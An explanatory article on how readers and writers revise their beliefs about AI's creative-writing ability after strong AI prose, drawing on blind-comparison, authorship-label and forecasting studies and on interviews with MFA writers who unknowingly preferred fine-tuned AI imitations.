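# Capability reassessment: how people revise their beliefs about AI's creative writing after seeing strong work

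## What capability reassessment means and how it is studied

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) uses the term "capability reassessment" for a change of mind about AI's writing ability that trained writers described in interviews. One graduate student of fiction, on learning that AI had produced prose that judges in the study preferred to human prose, said he was "just confused" and "didn't think that it had progressed to that level of sophistication". The AI was a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which writes by predicting text from patterns in many books and web pages.

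The paper uses the term for moments when people "substantially revise their prior beliefs" about the limits of AI as a creative writer. "Substantially" excludes readers who find an AI story only a little better than expected, though Chakrabarty and Dhillon set no threshold. They coded interview transcripts line by line and grouped the remarks into themes. Capability reassessment was one of these themes, so the term describes what people said about their own thinking and isn't measured on a scale. The belief can be quite narrow. For example, another writer thought the excerpts read like the work of someone who "understands irony, which is not something that I thought that AI could do".

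Surprise alone does not count as capability reassessment. Chakrabarty and Dhillon put shock under a separate theme, expectation violation. This separation makes sense because a reader can be horrified to learn that AI wrote a passage, then later decide that 400 words aren't evidence that AI can write a novel and return to their earlier beliefs.

### Belief, liking, detection and approval

A capability belief is a belief about what an AI system can produce. People can easily confuse it with liking a given text, being able to tell who or what wrote it, or approving of AI as an author. Someone who says "AI can't write" could mean any of these.

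Suppose the editor of a small magazine accepts a ghost story and then learns that a chatbot wrote it. She had thought that AI could not keep a secret from the reader for ten pages, and now she thinks it can. Her capability belief has changed, but she may still find the story as chilling as before, refuse to print it, and fail to spot the next AI story. Her other attitudes can also change while her capability belief stays the same. If a colleague points out that frightened characters in AI stories often feel their chests tighten, she will start catching submissions she used to miss, without thinking any better or worse of the prose. If she rereads the ghost story and it bores her, she can still believe that AI is able to keep a secret. And if the magazine opens a labelled AI section and she comes to accept it, her opinion of what AI can write need not have changed.

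Researchers ask about these things separately, though seldom about all of them at once. The survey in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) measures capability belief with items such as "I think AI can be creative on its own", which people rate from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The longer questionnaire in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) has 23 items. Some are about ability (AI writing lacks emotional depth, AI struggles to produce anything truly creative), and others are about the respondent's own plans, such as an intention to hand more writing tasks to AI. Combining these items into one "attitude to AI" score would lose the distinction, because a person can plan to delegate every email to a chatbot and still think it is very bad at fiction.

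In the experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, evaluators went through each story three times. They first rated its creativity and emotional qualities, then guessed how likely it was that AI had written it, and finally learned whether the writer had used AI and judged the writer's claim to own the story. This order kept the guess from affecting the ratings, and kept feelings about AI assistance from affecting either. Evaluators answered general questions about AI at the end.

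Most people are bad at detecting AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) collects earlier results, including six experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-written self-presentations with 50 to 52% accuracy, about what guessing would give. In other work, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers of poems were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. People who use language models daily for their own writing are an exception, at least on non-fiction.

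Software now detects AI writing far better than the typical reader does. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts while wrongly flagging one of 9,687 human texts. These figures measure how recognisable AI prose is, not how good it is. The researchers also recount a prize dispute that involved the same distinction. Readers online suspected that one of the regional winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize had used AI, and *Granta*, which had published his story that May, asked the chatbot Claude whether AI had written it. A finding that AI wrote the story could have disqualified it without showing that it was bad. The author was cleared, and the story went on to win the overall prize.

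### Blind comparisons, labels and reveals

In a blind comparison, readers judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them, which limits the influence of prejudice for or against AI. Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, had 58 readers with creative-writing backgrounds rank four endings for each of 25 Japanese stories. One ending was by the original author, two were by ChatGPT-4, and one was edited by the author from ChatGPT-4's output. The edited endings ranked highest for quality, though the differences in quality were small, and lowest for originality. Even blind results therefore depend on what readers are asked to judge.

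A blind comparison provides evidence that should inform people's beliefs about AI's capability. On its own, it cannot show whether people revise those beliefs, because readers who never learn which text came from AI have no reason to do so.

An authorship label attributes a text to a person or an AI, whether truthfully or not. Researchers can show two groups the same text with different labels and compare their ratings. The label penalty is any drop in rating under the AI label. In Stuff (2025), researchers described such a test with more than 650 people and a story that ChatGPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Participants said they preferred human work, but most spent the same time and money whichever label they saw.

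When readers rate a story lower because it is labelled as AI-written, the penalty has at least two possible causes, so it is hard to use as a measure of belief. Readers may look for faults because they expect AI prose to be poor, which is a belief about capability, or they may disapprove of AI writing stories at all. PsyPost reported five experiments that bear on this. Before reading AI-written stories, people read articles about the impressive cognitive or emotional abilities of machines, and in some versions the researchers gave the program a name and a gender. None of this reliably reduced the penalty. That points towards disapproval, or at least suggests that low expectations aren't the whole explanation. The result isn't conclusive, because an article praising AI is weaker evidence of its ability than a good story, and some of those readers may never have changed their belief.

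A reveal happens when a reader who has already judged a text learns that AI wrote it. It can affect the reader more than a label does, because the reader has already committed to a judgment. Someone who praised a passage for its voice cannot easily claim afterwards that the voice was never there. Chakrabarty and Dhillon therefore planned to read writers' written reasons back to them and ask how they felt about those reasons now. But researchers learn about a reader's beliefs from a reveal only if they ask about them. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people rated the quality of some stories, guessed whether AI had generated them, learned the answer, and then said how it changed their feelings towards the stories. Such answers can be sincere, but they may not show what the person thinks AI can do.

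Researchers can observe revision directly only if they measure a person's belief both before and after the reading. The belief held before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the belief held after it is the posterior. Suppose the magazine editor would have given AI one chance in ten of writing a ghost story she'd accept, and after the reveal gives it six in ten. The revision is the difference between those two figures. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the size that difference should have. An interviewer who meets her only afterwards can record her posterior but has to rely on her memory of the prior, which may be wrong. Someone who has just had a shock may remember having been surer than she was, and someone embarrassed by it may remember having suspected all along. The remarks from the trained writers have this weakness, since they were interviewed a few weeks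 after the judging and nobody had measured their beliefs about AI's capability before it.

The before-and-after design is feasible. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) used it with 261 readers in Japan in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. Each read four short texts, drawn from a pool that ranged from apology letters to a passage from a novel, and rated 27 statements about the supposed author's trustworthiness, competence and likability. The researchers then told readers that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, highlighted the sentences, and asked them to rate the same statements again. In fact, AI had written all of the text. A lower competence rating after the disclosure means the reader thinks less of the human author, but the same reader may think more highly of the AI, now crediting it with the good sentences.

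Nakano and colleagues' design would test capability reassessment directly if its questions were about AI's ability. They could hide the purpose of their study until the reveal because nothing in the first round mentioned AI. A question about what AI can write would expose that purpose, and the reading would no longer be blind. Researchers could ask it days earlier or include it among questions on other subjects. They would also need a comparison group who answered twice without reading any AI fiction, in case people's answers change anyway.

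### Prompting and fine-tuning

What AI can do also depends on how someone gets the model to write. Prompting means giving a model instructions and examples without changing the model itself. Prompts range from minimal to elaborate. For one set of story endings, Asano and Bastos gave ChatGPT-4 only the first half of each story, and for another they added detailed instructions to write as an experienced author of fiction. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's prompts contained twenty excerpts by a well-known author, a description of that author's style, and what the new passage should contain.

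Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen texts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon bought the books of 30 living authors and cut them into passages. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe the content of each passage in plain terms, then trained it to produce the original passage from the description, one author at a time. This took on average 583 times as much text as prompting did. Expert judges mostly preferred the human excerpts to those produced by prompting, but fine-tuning reversed this preference.

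A writer who revises a belief after reading prose from a fine-tuned model has learned what a model can do after training on an author's complete works. That doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot can do the same from a one-line request.

### How well AI writes fiction in late 2026

AI now writes short fiction that many ordinary readers enjoy and that professionals sometimes choose over human work. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), a December radio programme, presented research co-authored by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University suggesting that people are poor at telling the two apart and may be quite happy with AI fiction. According to CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026), participants in the Villanova research found AI short stories more engaging but valued work more when they believed a human had written it.

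Professional opinion is more mixed. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared scripts for short dramas and generally preferred the human ones, most often criticizing the AI's dialogue. But the one professional screenwriter among them preferred the better of two AI versions to the human script in 9 of 15 pairs. Although this is one person's taste, and two of the other readers were authors of the paper, it counts against the idea that only untrained readers prefer AI writing.

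The remaining weaknesses in AI fiction are fairly specific. StoryScope, a 2026 study covered by 404 Media, found that AI fiction has simpler narratives than human fiction, with fewer characters and places, and overwrites bodily sensation, such as describing fear as a tightening chest and a cold sweat. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) scored GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on narrative properties, using language models to extract information from the text and fixed rules to grade it. Both models did well on properties that relied on clarity and local consistency, but poorly at holding back exposition until the story needed it. The paper suggests this is because companies train assistants to answer questions and resolve uncertainty, whereas a story often has to keep a question open. *Fabula* (2026) reports that readers have tended to find unaided model prose inferior to human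 writing, but that the gap has been narrowing with each new generation of models.

Many of the experiments on readers used models much older than the current ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, and Nakano and colleagues also used GPT-4o. Asano and Bastos used ChatGPT-4, which is older still. Even the models in the book-writing comparison from May are no longer the newest, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* is dated November 9, 2026. The older experiments are therefore better read as a lower bound on AI's current ability. It is harder to say what they imply about belief today, because a reader's surprise depends on how what she read differs from what she expected. Since 2024 the writing has improved, but readers have also had two more years of chatbots from which to form their expectations.

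## What people expect of AI writing before they read it

Few readers now come to AI writing without an opinion of it. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, an online experiment by Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), 91% of the 297 participants had already used an AI writing assistant. Such people have probably seen mostly the prose that a chatbot produces by default, such as an email, a summary or a birthday poem from a one-line request.

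AI prose has a poor reputation. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention a common complaint on social media and in the press that it has a disembodied "robovoice". They cite earlier work in which Chakrabarty and others found that text from widely used models was full of clichés, purple prose, poorly constructed sentences and unnecessary exposition. They also cite other researchers who found that AI use makes creative work more alike.

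People who expect little of AI writing after reading a lot of default output are judging that output fairly. They would be wrong to treat it as the limit of what a model can do, because the expert judges' preferences showed that fine-tuned models can do much better.

A second source of low expectations is the claim that a model can only recombine what people have already written, so a new AI story is a blurred copy of old ones. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made an early version of this argument in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He opened with a photocopier that labelled three rooms of different sizes with the same area, and he wrote that ChatGPT offers paraphrases while Google offers quotations.

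However, models' training on a vast amount of text can also be a reason to expect more of their creative writing. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) point out that psychologists consider connecting distant ideas an important part of creativity, and a language model has many such ideas to draw on. They also give a reason to expect less, which is that a good story depends on understanding people's emotions, and humans were still better at this. They concluded that only a test could settle the question.

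### Chiang's argument that AI won't make art

Some people expect little of AI because of what they think art is. *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (Chiang, 2024) took a position of this kind in *The New Yorker* and drew at least two published replies within a week.

Chiang defines art, roughly, as "something that results from making a lot of choices". A writer makes about one choice per word, so a ten-thousand-word story involves about ten thousand. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program has to fill in the rest. In Chiang's view, it can do this mainly by averaging other writers' choices, which produces bland prose, or by imitating one writer, which produces a derivative story. He doesn't accept that the person's hundred choices are the important ones. He doubts that a thriller would be as entertaining if you replaced every sentence with another that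 meant the same.

He also argues that language requires an intention to communicate. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it feels nothing and wants nothing, so in Chiang's view it isn't using language. This argument doesn't depend on originality. Millions of people have said "I'm sorry" before, and an apology still means something when the person is sincere. Similarly, he thinks a novel matters because it comes from someone's life and reaches someone else at a particular moment.

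Chiang allows exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to get the twenty he exhibited, and Chiang would call someone who worked with that much control an artist. He doubts that AI companies want to sell a writing tool that takes as much effort as writing a novel.

In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, published in *The Atlantic*, Wong (2024) asked what ratio of decisions to words would be enough to make something art. He listed artists who gave up control on purpose. A famous Dada collage consists of strips of paper pasted where they fell, Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones, and Vera Molnar used simple algorithms to place lines and colours. These examples complicate the view that art can be measured by counting choices. They give less support to the idea of AI as an author, because a person chose the method in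 each case. Wong accepts this, and he agrees with Chiang that AI programs lack intention. He regards them as tools that artists can use.

In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, Oliver (2024) agreed that AI wasn't writing good poetry at the time, and found this mysterious given how well it did other things. But he rejected the further claim that the nature of the technology means it can never produce good art.

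Chiang's claim that AI prose will be bland or derivative is a prediction about the text, so someone who later reads a strong AI story can find that the prediction is false. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's fine-tuned models imitated single authors, one of the methods Chiang dismissed, and the expert judges still mostly preferred the results. (The human writers in that experiment imitated the same authors, so this is better evidence against "bad" than against "derivative".) Chiang's claim about intention is not a prediction about the text, so a reader who holds only that view can admire a story, learn that AI wrote it, and have no capability belief to revise.

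Chiang later made a prediction about readers too, in an interview published by TU Dresden. He asked people to imagine a machine that produces a deeply moving image, then another at every press of a button. He suggested that nobody could respond with rapture to all of them. If he is right, people could come to value AI art less as they see more of it, even while they think each piece is very well made.

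### How expectation colours reading

In 2024 the psychologists Tanja Messingschlager and Markus Appel tested whether people read a story differently when they believe AI wrote it. Homo Fictus Bulletin's *Does AI Authorship Undermine Reader Engagement?* (2025) describes their two experiments. In the first, each participant read a short biography presenting the author as either a human or an AI, and then a piece of contemporary fiction. Humans had written all the stories. Participants then rated how far the story had absorbed them (their "narrative transportation"), how eerie it felt, and how willing they were to share it.

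Readers who believed the author was an AI felt less absorbed in the story. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, these readers also found it less eerie, and they were just as willing to share it. Neither openness to new experiences nor a liking for technology changed the effect on absorption.

Appel and colleagues report differences of d = 0.45 and d = 0.44 in this research. The statistic d is the gap between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen reader from the "human author" group would be more absorbed than one from the "AI author" group about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The difference is noticeable, but many readers in the "AI author" group were still more absorbed than readers in the "human author" group.

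The second experiment added science fiction. The AI label again reduced absorption in contemporary stories but did not significantly affect it in science fiction. Homo Fictus Bulletin suggests that readers may see AI as a more credible author in a genre about technology. These results suggest that expectations contribute to the label's effect, since readers who simply objected to AI authors should object to them in science fiction too. However, the attempts described earlier to remove the label penalty by praising AI's abilities mostly failed, which is evidence against this explanation. Science fiction readers may also object less to AI in the first place, or the experiment may have missed a small effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask people what they expect before giving them the stories.

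In 2023, the text itself gave readers some reason to expect an AI story to absorb them less than a human one, even one by an amateur. Appel and colleagues had 100 German students and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write entertaining stories of up to 400 words from the same 100 prompts. They then gave 380 new readers one story each without saying who had written it. Readers found the AI stories as novel and entertaining as the students' but were less absorbed in them. The researchers traced this difference statistically to ChatGPT's use of fewer personal pronouns.

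Zhou and colleagues come closer to measuring the belief itself. They asked each participant to imagine writing ten short pieces with an AI tool, five creative and five professional. When participants clicked a button, the tool continued the text. GPT-4 had produced the openings and continuations in advance, and the researchers had revised them. The researchers varied how the words appeared on the screen: slowly, at medium speed, fast, backwards or in random order. At the end, participants rated how far they agreed that AI can be creative on its own.

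People who believed in AI's creativity found the text more comfortable to read and the tool more human and more trustworthy. All three relationships were statistically significant but very small. The researchers report a partial eta squared below 0.01 for each, so the belief accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings once other factors in the analysis were set aside. Their other statistics imply about 0.8% for comfort, 0.7% for humanness and 0.5% for trust. The way the words appeared accounted for 19%, 7% and 3%, respectively.

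Even these small figures need caution. Zhou and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis before running the study. They asked about creativity after the reading, so a pleasant session with the tool could have raised people's opinion of AI, rather than a good opinion of AI making the session more pleasant. The analysis also seems to treat 2,970 ratings from 297 people as independent, which makes weak relationships look more certain than they are. And the participants were judging a tool that helped with their imagined writing rather than a finished story.

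Readers can attribute qualities to prose that come from how it is presented. One study participant thought that "the random had a lot more creativity to it", although the researchers had assigned texts to display styles by chance. Another said that slow text gave the illusion that the computer was using more power and so giving a more accurate answer.

### Guessing who wrote it

Expectations also affect guesses about authorship. A reader who expects AI writing to be clumsy will take polish as a sign of a human writer. If AI writing is polished, the reader's guesses will be less accurate than chance.

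Suppose a reader gets 100 human stories and 100 AI stories, and 60 of the human stories and 70 of the AI stories are polished. If she labels every polished story "human" and every clumsy one "AI", she is right about 60 human stories and 30 AI stories, or 45% of the 200.

The 46.6% accuracy mentioned earlier for poetry is close to this. In that 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people ten poems each, some by well-known poets and some written by ChatGPT in those poets' styles. The participants, who weren't poetry experts, made 16,340 judgments in all and called the AI poems human more often than the human ones. Guessing would have given a score of about 50%, and with that many judgments a lower score is very unlikely to be chance, so the participants must have been using misleading cues.

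Porter and Machery argue that people who seldom read poetry liked the AI poems more because the poems were simpler and easier to understand. These readers then took liking a poem as evidence of a human author, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. The model was from the GPT-3.5 generation, so as a test of AI poetry the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The wrong inference doesn't depend on the model, though, and the Villanova research suggests that readers of fiction still guess authorship badly.

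The rule also keeps the reader from correcting the belief behind it. Of the 200 stories in the example, she labelled 70 as AI, all of them clumsy, but people wrote 40 of those. As far as she can tell, she has now seen 70 more pieces of bad AI writing, while the 70 polished AI stories have improved her opinion of human authors. Better AI prose won't correct her, because she will recognise even less of it. She needs someone to tell her which stories AI wrote, which is why a reveal can have such a large effect.

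People who have come to expect smooth, competent prose from AI may also start to wrongly suspect human writers whose prose is like this of using AI.

### When AI researchers expected a bestseller

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The respondents expected AI to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and performing surgery by 2053.

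A different team repeated the survey in 2019. The researchers surveyed for Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. That is 15 years earlier than the 2016 forecast if that forecast was 2049, and 25 years earlier if it was 2059, the figure Zhang and colleagues give. Their figure apparently differs because they re-analysed the old answers with a different method for combining individual forecasts. They thought the earlier date might reflect recent advances in language models. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 team had reworded many questions, so much of their data isn't directly comparable with the other surveys.

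AI Impacts, a research project that had helped run the 2016 survey, ran two more in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents estimated when AI could write a novel or short story good enough to make the *New York Times* bestseller list. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, do it within a year.

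AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years. Writing bestselling fiction was one of them, so its median forecast was 2033 or earlier, several years sooner than the 2022 median. Among respondents who named a year for an even chance, the forecast year was about six years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.7 years). No other task moved as far, and the average shift was one year. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and is a plausible cause of the change. If it was the cause, AI writing surprised AI researchers too.

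The surveys mostly reached different people, so the shift doesn't show how far any one researcher changed their mind. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers that the same 49 researchers gave in 2016 and 2019. That group's forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant.

It is hard to say whether the bestseller forecast has come true, partly because it is about what a lab could do and partly because a famous name or a large publicity budget can make a mediocre book a bestseller. Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 survey's 32 narrow tasks in February 2023 and judged that AI had achieved 10 of them. Since then, models have written short passages that experts prefer to work by trained writers. Long books remain harder, partly because of the trouble with exposition described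 earlier. The "short story" half of the question therefore looks much closer to being met than the "novel" half.

More recent forecasts set a higher literary standard. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI, described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would pick this scenario as the closest match to reality. The post mistakenly reported this figure as the scenario's probability, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, corrected it after criticism. The scenario also includes new cures for cancer and AI that outcompetes any software engineer, so the answers are weak evidence of what the experts expect of AI novels in particular.

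### Why the same passage surprises one reader and not another

How much a strong AI story ought to change someone's mind depends on the prior. Take three readers who are considering the claim that AI can regularly write publishable fiction. They agree about the evidence. If the claim is true, half of the AI stories they see should be as good as the one they have just read. If it is false, one in twenty might be, through luck or heavy editing by a person. They differ only in how likely they thought the claim was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives these results:

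| Reader | Belief in the claim before | Chance she gave to an AI story this good | Belief in the claim after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sceptic | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| Doubter | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| Daily user of AI | 70% | 37% | 96% |

The sceptic has the most reason to be surprised, but her belief changes the least of the three. She was so sure that AI couldn't do this that she still finds luck or a hidden editor more likely. The doubter's belief changes the most. The daily user becomes more confident without being especially surprised. A fourth reader, who gave the claim no chance, would not change her mind whatever she read.

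Shock is a poor measure of how much people revise their beliefs. The number of people who report a change of mind in any study depends on who took part and when, as well as on how good the prose was. The same story could astonish someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and seem ordinary to someone who had used a newer model that morning.

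## Trained writers learn that they preferred AI prose

The clearest accounts of capability reassessment come from trained writers who competed against AI in a blind contest, judged the entries, and later learned that they had sometimes chosen the AI's. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited 28 of these writers, aged 25 to 35, mostly from leading American graduate programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. All but one held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. Nearly all had published in literary magazines, and several have since won prestigious fellowships or signed contracts with major publishers. All had taught writing to undergraduates, so they were used to reading other people's drafts closely.

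### The contest

Five doctoral students of English literature helped the researchers choose 50 acclaimed authors for the contestants to imitate, including Virginia Woolf, Stephen King and Sally Rooney. The researchers wrote a detailed description of the content of a published passage by each author. Contestants had to write a new passage with the same content, in the author's style and at about the same length (200 to 450 words). Those imitating Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, were told that the narrator talks on the phone with a distracted friend at the gym, buys a TV and video recorder on September 11 to record the news, and keeps rewatching footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower.

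The writers chose which authors to imitate, took as long as they liked and received $75 per excerpt. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one excerpt per author, working from the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. The researchers paired each of these 150 excerpts with a human one. They also tested the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o described earlier, one for each of 30 living authors. The training data for these models left out the passages that the writers had to recreate. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, and the researchers paired it with each of the three human versions, making 90 pairs. The results for fine-tuning therefore rest on only 30 AI excerpts.

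The 28 writers then became the expert judges, though none judged their own work. Another 131 judges were lay readers, all college-educated and born in Britain or the United States. For each pair of excerpts, judges chose either the better written one or the one closer in style to the original passage, shown alongside. Three experts and five lay readers voted on each pair, and the majority decided. Judges also explained each choice in two to five sentences, quoting from the excerpts. The researchers never told them which excerpts came from AI.

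The study compared AI imitations only with human ones, because judges might have recognised the original authors' passages or found them online. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, a podcast conversation about this research, mistakenly states in its introduction that graduate students preferred AI imitations of Junot Díaz to Díaz's own work. The students preferred the AI imitations to those written by other graduate students.

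### What the judges preferred

The table gives the share of pairs in which most judges chose the AI text.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI (150 pairs) | Fine-tuned AI (90 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay readers, writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Experts, closeness of style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers, closeness of style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

Experts judged the human text better written in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, but the AI text better written in 62.2% of the fine-tuned pairs. The reversal didn't come from dropping the weaker models, since GPT-4o alone went from winning 12% of its pairs to winning 62%. (The prompted pairs covered all 50 authors and the fine-tuned pairs only 30, so even this comparison isn't perfect.)

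In one pair, a human writer and a prompted Gemini each imitated Roxane Gay's writing about being a "bad feminist". The human writer put the narrator in a subway station with a rat and returned to the rat in the last line. Gemini kept restating one idea, in phrases such as "a kaleidoscope of conflicting emotions". All three experts preferred the human text, and one listed five phrases in the AI text that repeated the same concept.

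The fine-tuned imitation of George Saunders is about a man who plans to assassinate a premier. He sits in a car in his dead uncle's garage, "eating Lorna Doones and listening to traffic reports", and justifies the killing to God. All three experts preferred it to the human version. One thought the Lorna Doone cookies and the appeal to God gave insight into the man's character, and another liked the "slight ludicrousness" of the tone.

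The experts mostly agreed with one another. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On writing quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 for the prompted pairs and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. A kappa of 0.67 implies that two experts judging the same pair chose the same text about five times in six, so the 62.2% didn't come from guessing. Lay readers' kappas ranged from 0.07 to 0.22, not much better than chance.

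The paper is inconsistent about the lay readers. According to its abstract, they "consistently preferred AI writing", and with fine-tuned text they did. With prompted text, they chose the AI excerpt for quality in 56% of pairs and slightly favoured the human text on style. The results section treats the 56% as no clear preference, and chance could easily produce that result in 150 pairs.

### A companion study with more readers

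Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, analysed a larger set of 10,920 judgments and increased the lay group from 131 readers to 516. The expert judgments appear to be the same as before, because the numbers of experts and pairs and the agreement scores all match. The companion study therefore does not independently confirm the expert result.

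It does clear up the inconsistency about lay readers. Its figures imply that they chose prompted AI text for quality about 57% of the time, nearly the same as the earlier rate. With so many more readers, this result is very unlikely to be due to chance. They still had no clear preference on style. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do (human) readers prefer AI writers?* (2025), described the lay results for prompted text as "mixed".

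The companion study reports its main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For experts judging fine-tuned text, the odds ratio is 8.16 on style and 1.87 on quality. On style, experts chose the AI text with a probability of 74%, or odds of about 2.8 to 1. The odds of choosing the human text were 1 to 2.8. Dividing the first odds by the second gives about 8, although experts chose the AI text only about 2.8 times as often as the human text.

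The corresponding probability for quality is 58% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%, converted in the same way), so individual experts only modestly preferred the quality of the fine-tuned text. The first paper's 62.2% is a little higher because it counts majority votes, so a pair that splits the judges two to one counts as a full win. For prompted text, individual experts chose the AI for quality a little over a quarter of the time.

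Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested how fine-tuning had changed the prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted excerpts that Pangram rated as more AI-like, and the number of clichés explained about 16% of this link. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it. The experts' low opinion of AI prose had therefore matched real features of the prompted text, and fine-tuning largely removed them.

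Across the 30 authors, there was almost no relationship between the amount of training text and the AI's success, even though the researchers had 22 books by Haruki Murakami to train on and only two by Tony Tulathimutte. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81, not counting any work by a human editor. A writer who learned this would have reason to think that producing such prose didn't take extraordinary resources, provided that someone had the books.

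### The debrief

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty held hour-long video interviews with 21 of the 28 writers. A few days before the interview, each writer received a spreadsheet of 15 judgments on writing quality, all of which had favored AI. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred an AI excerpt to someone else's. The researchers picked the judgments at random from those AI had won, and included both prompted and fine-tuned text. The spreadsheet also gave each judge's reasons and had a column where the writer could agree, partly agree or disagree.

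The 28 writers' excerpts appeared in 240 pairs, fewer than nine per writer on average, so 15 judgments did not necessarily involve 15 different pieces of AI writing. Some of a writer's ten losses were probably different judges' verdicts on the same pair.

The interviewer had a prepared list of questions, starting with how technology had shaped the person's writing and what they thought about AI and creative writing. He would next ask what they first thought when they realised they had preferred AI prose. Then he would read out their own reasons for choosing an AI excerpt and ask, for instance, what it meant to them that they had credited AI with an "authentic voice".

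From the transcripts, the researchers grouped writers' reactions to the news into five themes. Three cover how writers explained the result, by reconsidering the criteria they had used (criteria reframing), how people and AI write (process attribution), or how the models work (technical sensemaking). The other two are expectation violation and capability reassessment.

### Shock and changed beliefs

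Expectation violation covers the writers' shock at learning that they had preferred AI prose. One writer was "a little humbled, but mostly upset" and called the result "deeply distressing". Another was "pretty horrified" and had a "chilled feeling". She found it "kind of scary" that AI had generated the excerpts entirely rather than helping a person write them.

The researchers' definition of this theme covers beliefs about what AI can do and about the reader's own ability to recognise AI writing. The news could contradict either. The horrified writer explained that she had thought she "had a better grasp of the ability to distinguish AI writing", so she was mistaken about her own ability. She could have known that AI was capable of good prose and still have been horrified that she hadn't spotted it.

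One of the researchers' two quotations for capability reassessment mixes the same two beliefs. The fiction student who hadn't thought that AI had reached "that level of sophistication" added that he had "always had faith" that people could tell human work from a machine's. He may well have revised his beliefs about both capability and detection, but only the first revision is capability reassessment.

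The other quotation, from the writer who was surprised that AI could understand irony, is the best example in the study because she describes an earlier belief, what replaced it, and the limits of her new belief. She often heard people say that AI was "just operating off of cliche". After seeing the excerpts, she described their author as "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny". She limited this judgment to individual lines and pointed out that the excerpts weren't a novel.

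Her higher opinion of AI's ability didn't make her like it more. She thought people should be more sceptical of AI because it was "a lot more threatening than people anticipate it being". Being sceptical of AI can mean doubting its ability or distrusting its effects, and she meant the latter.

Another writer had "never thought a machine would be capable of style". His remark is as clear a statement about AI's capability as either of the quotations above, but the researchers placed it under a theme about lost confidence, in a separate analysis of how the news affected writers' sense of themselves. A count of only the remarks under capability reassessment would leave out this evidence of changed beliefs.

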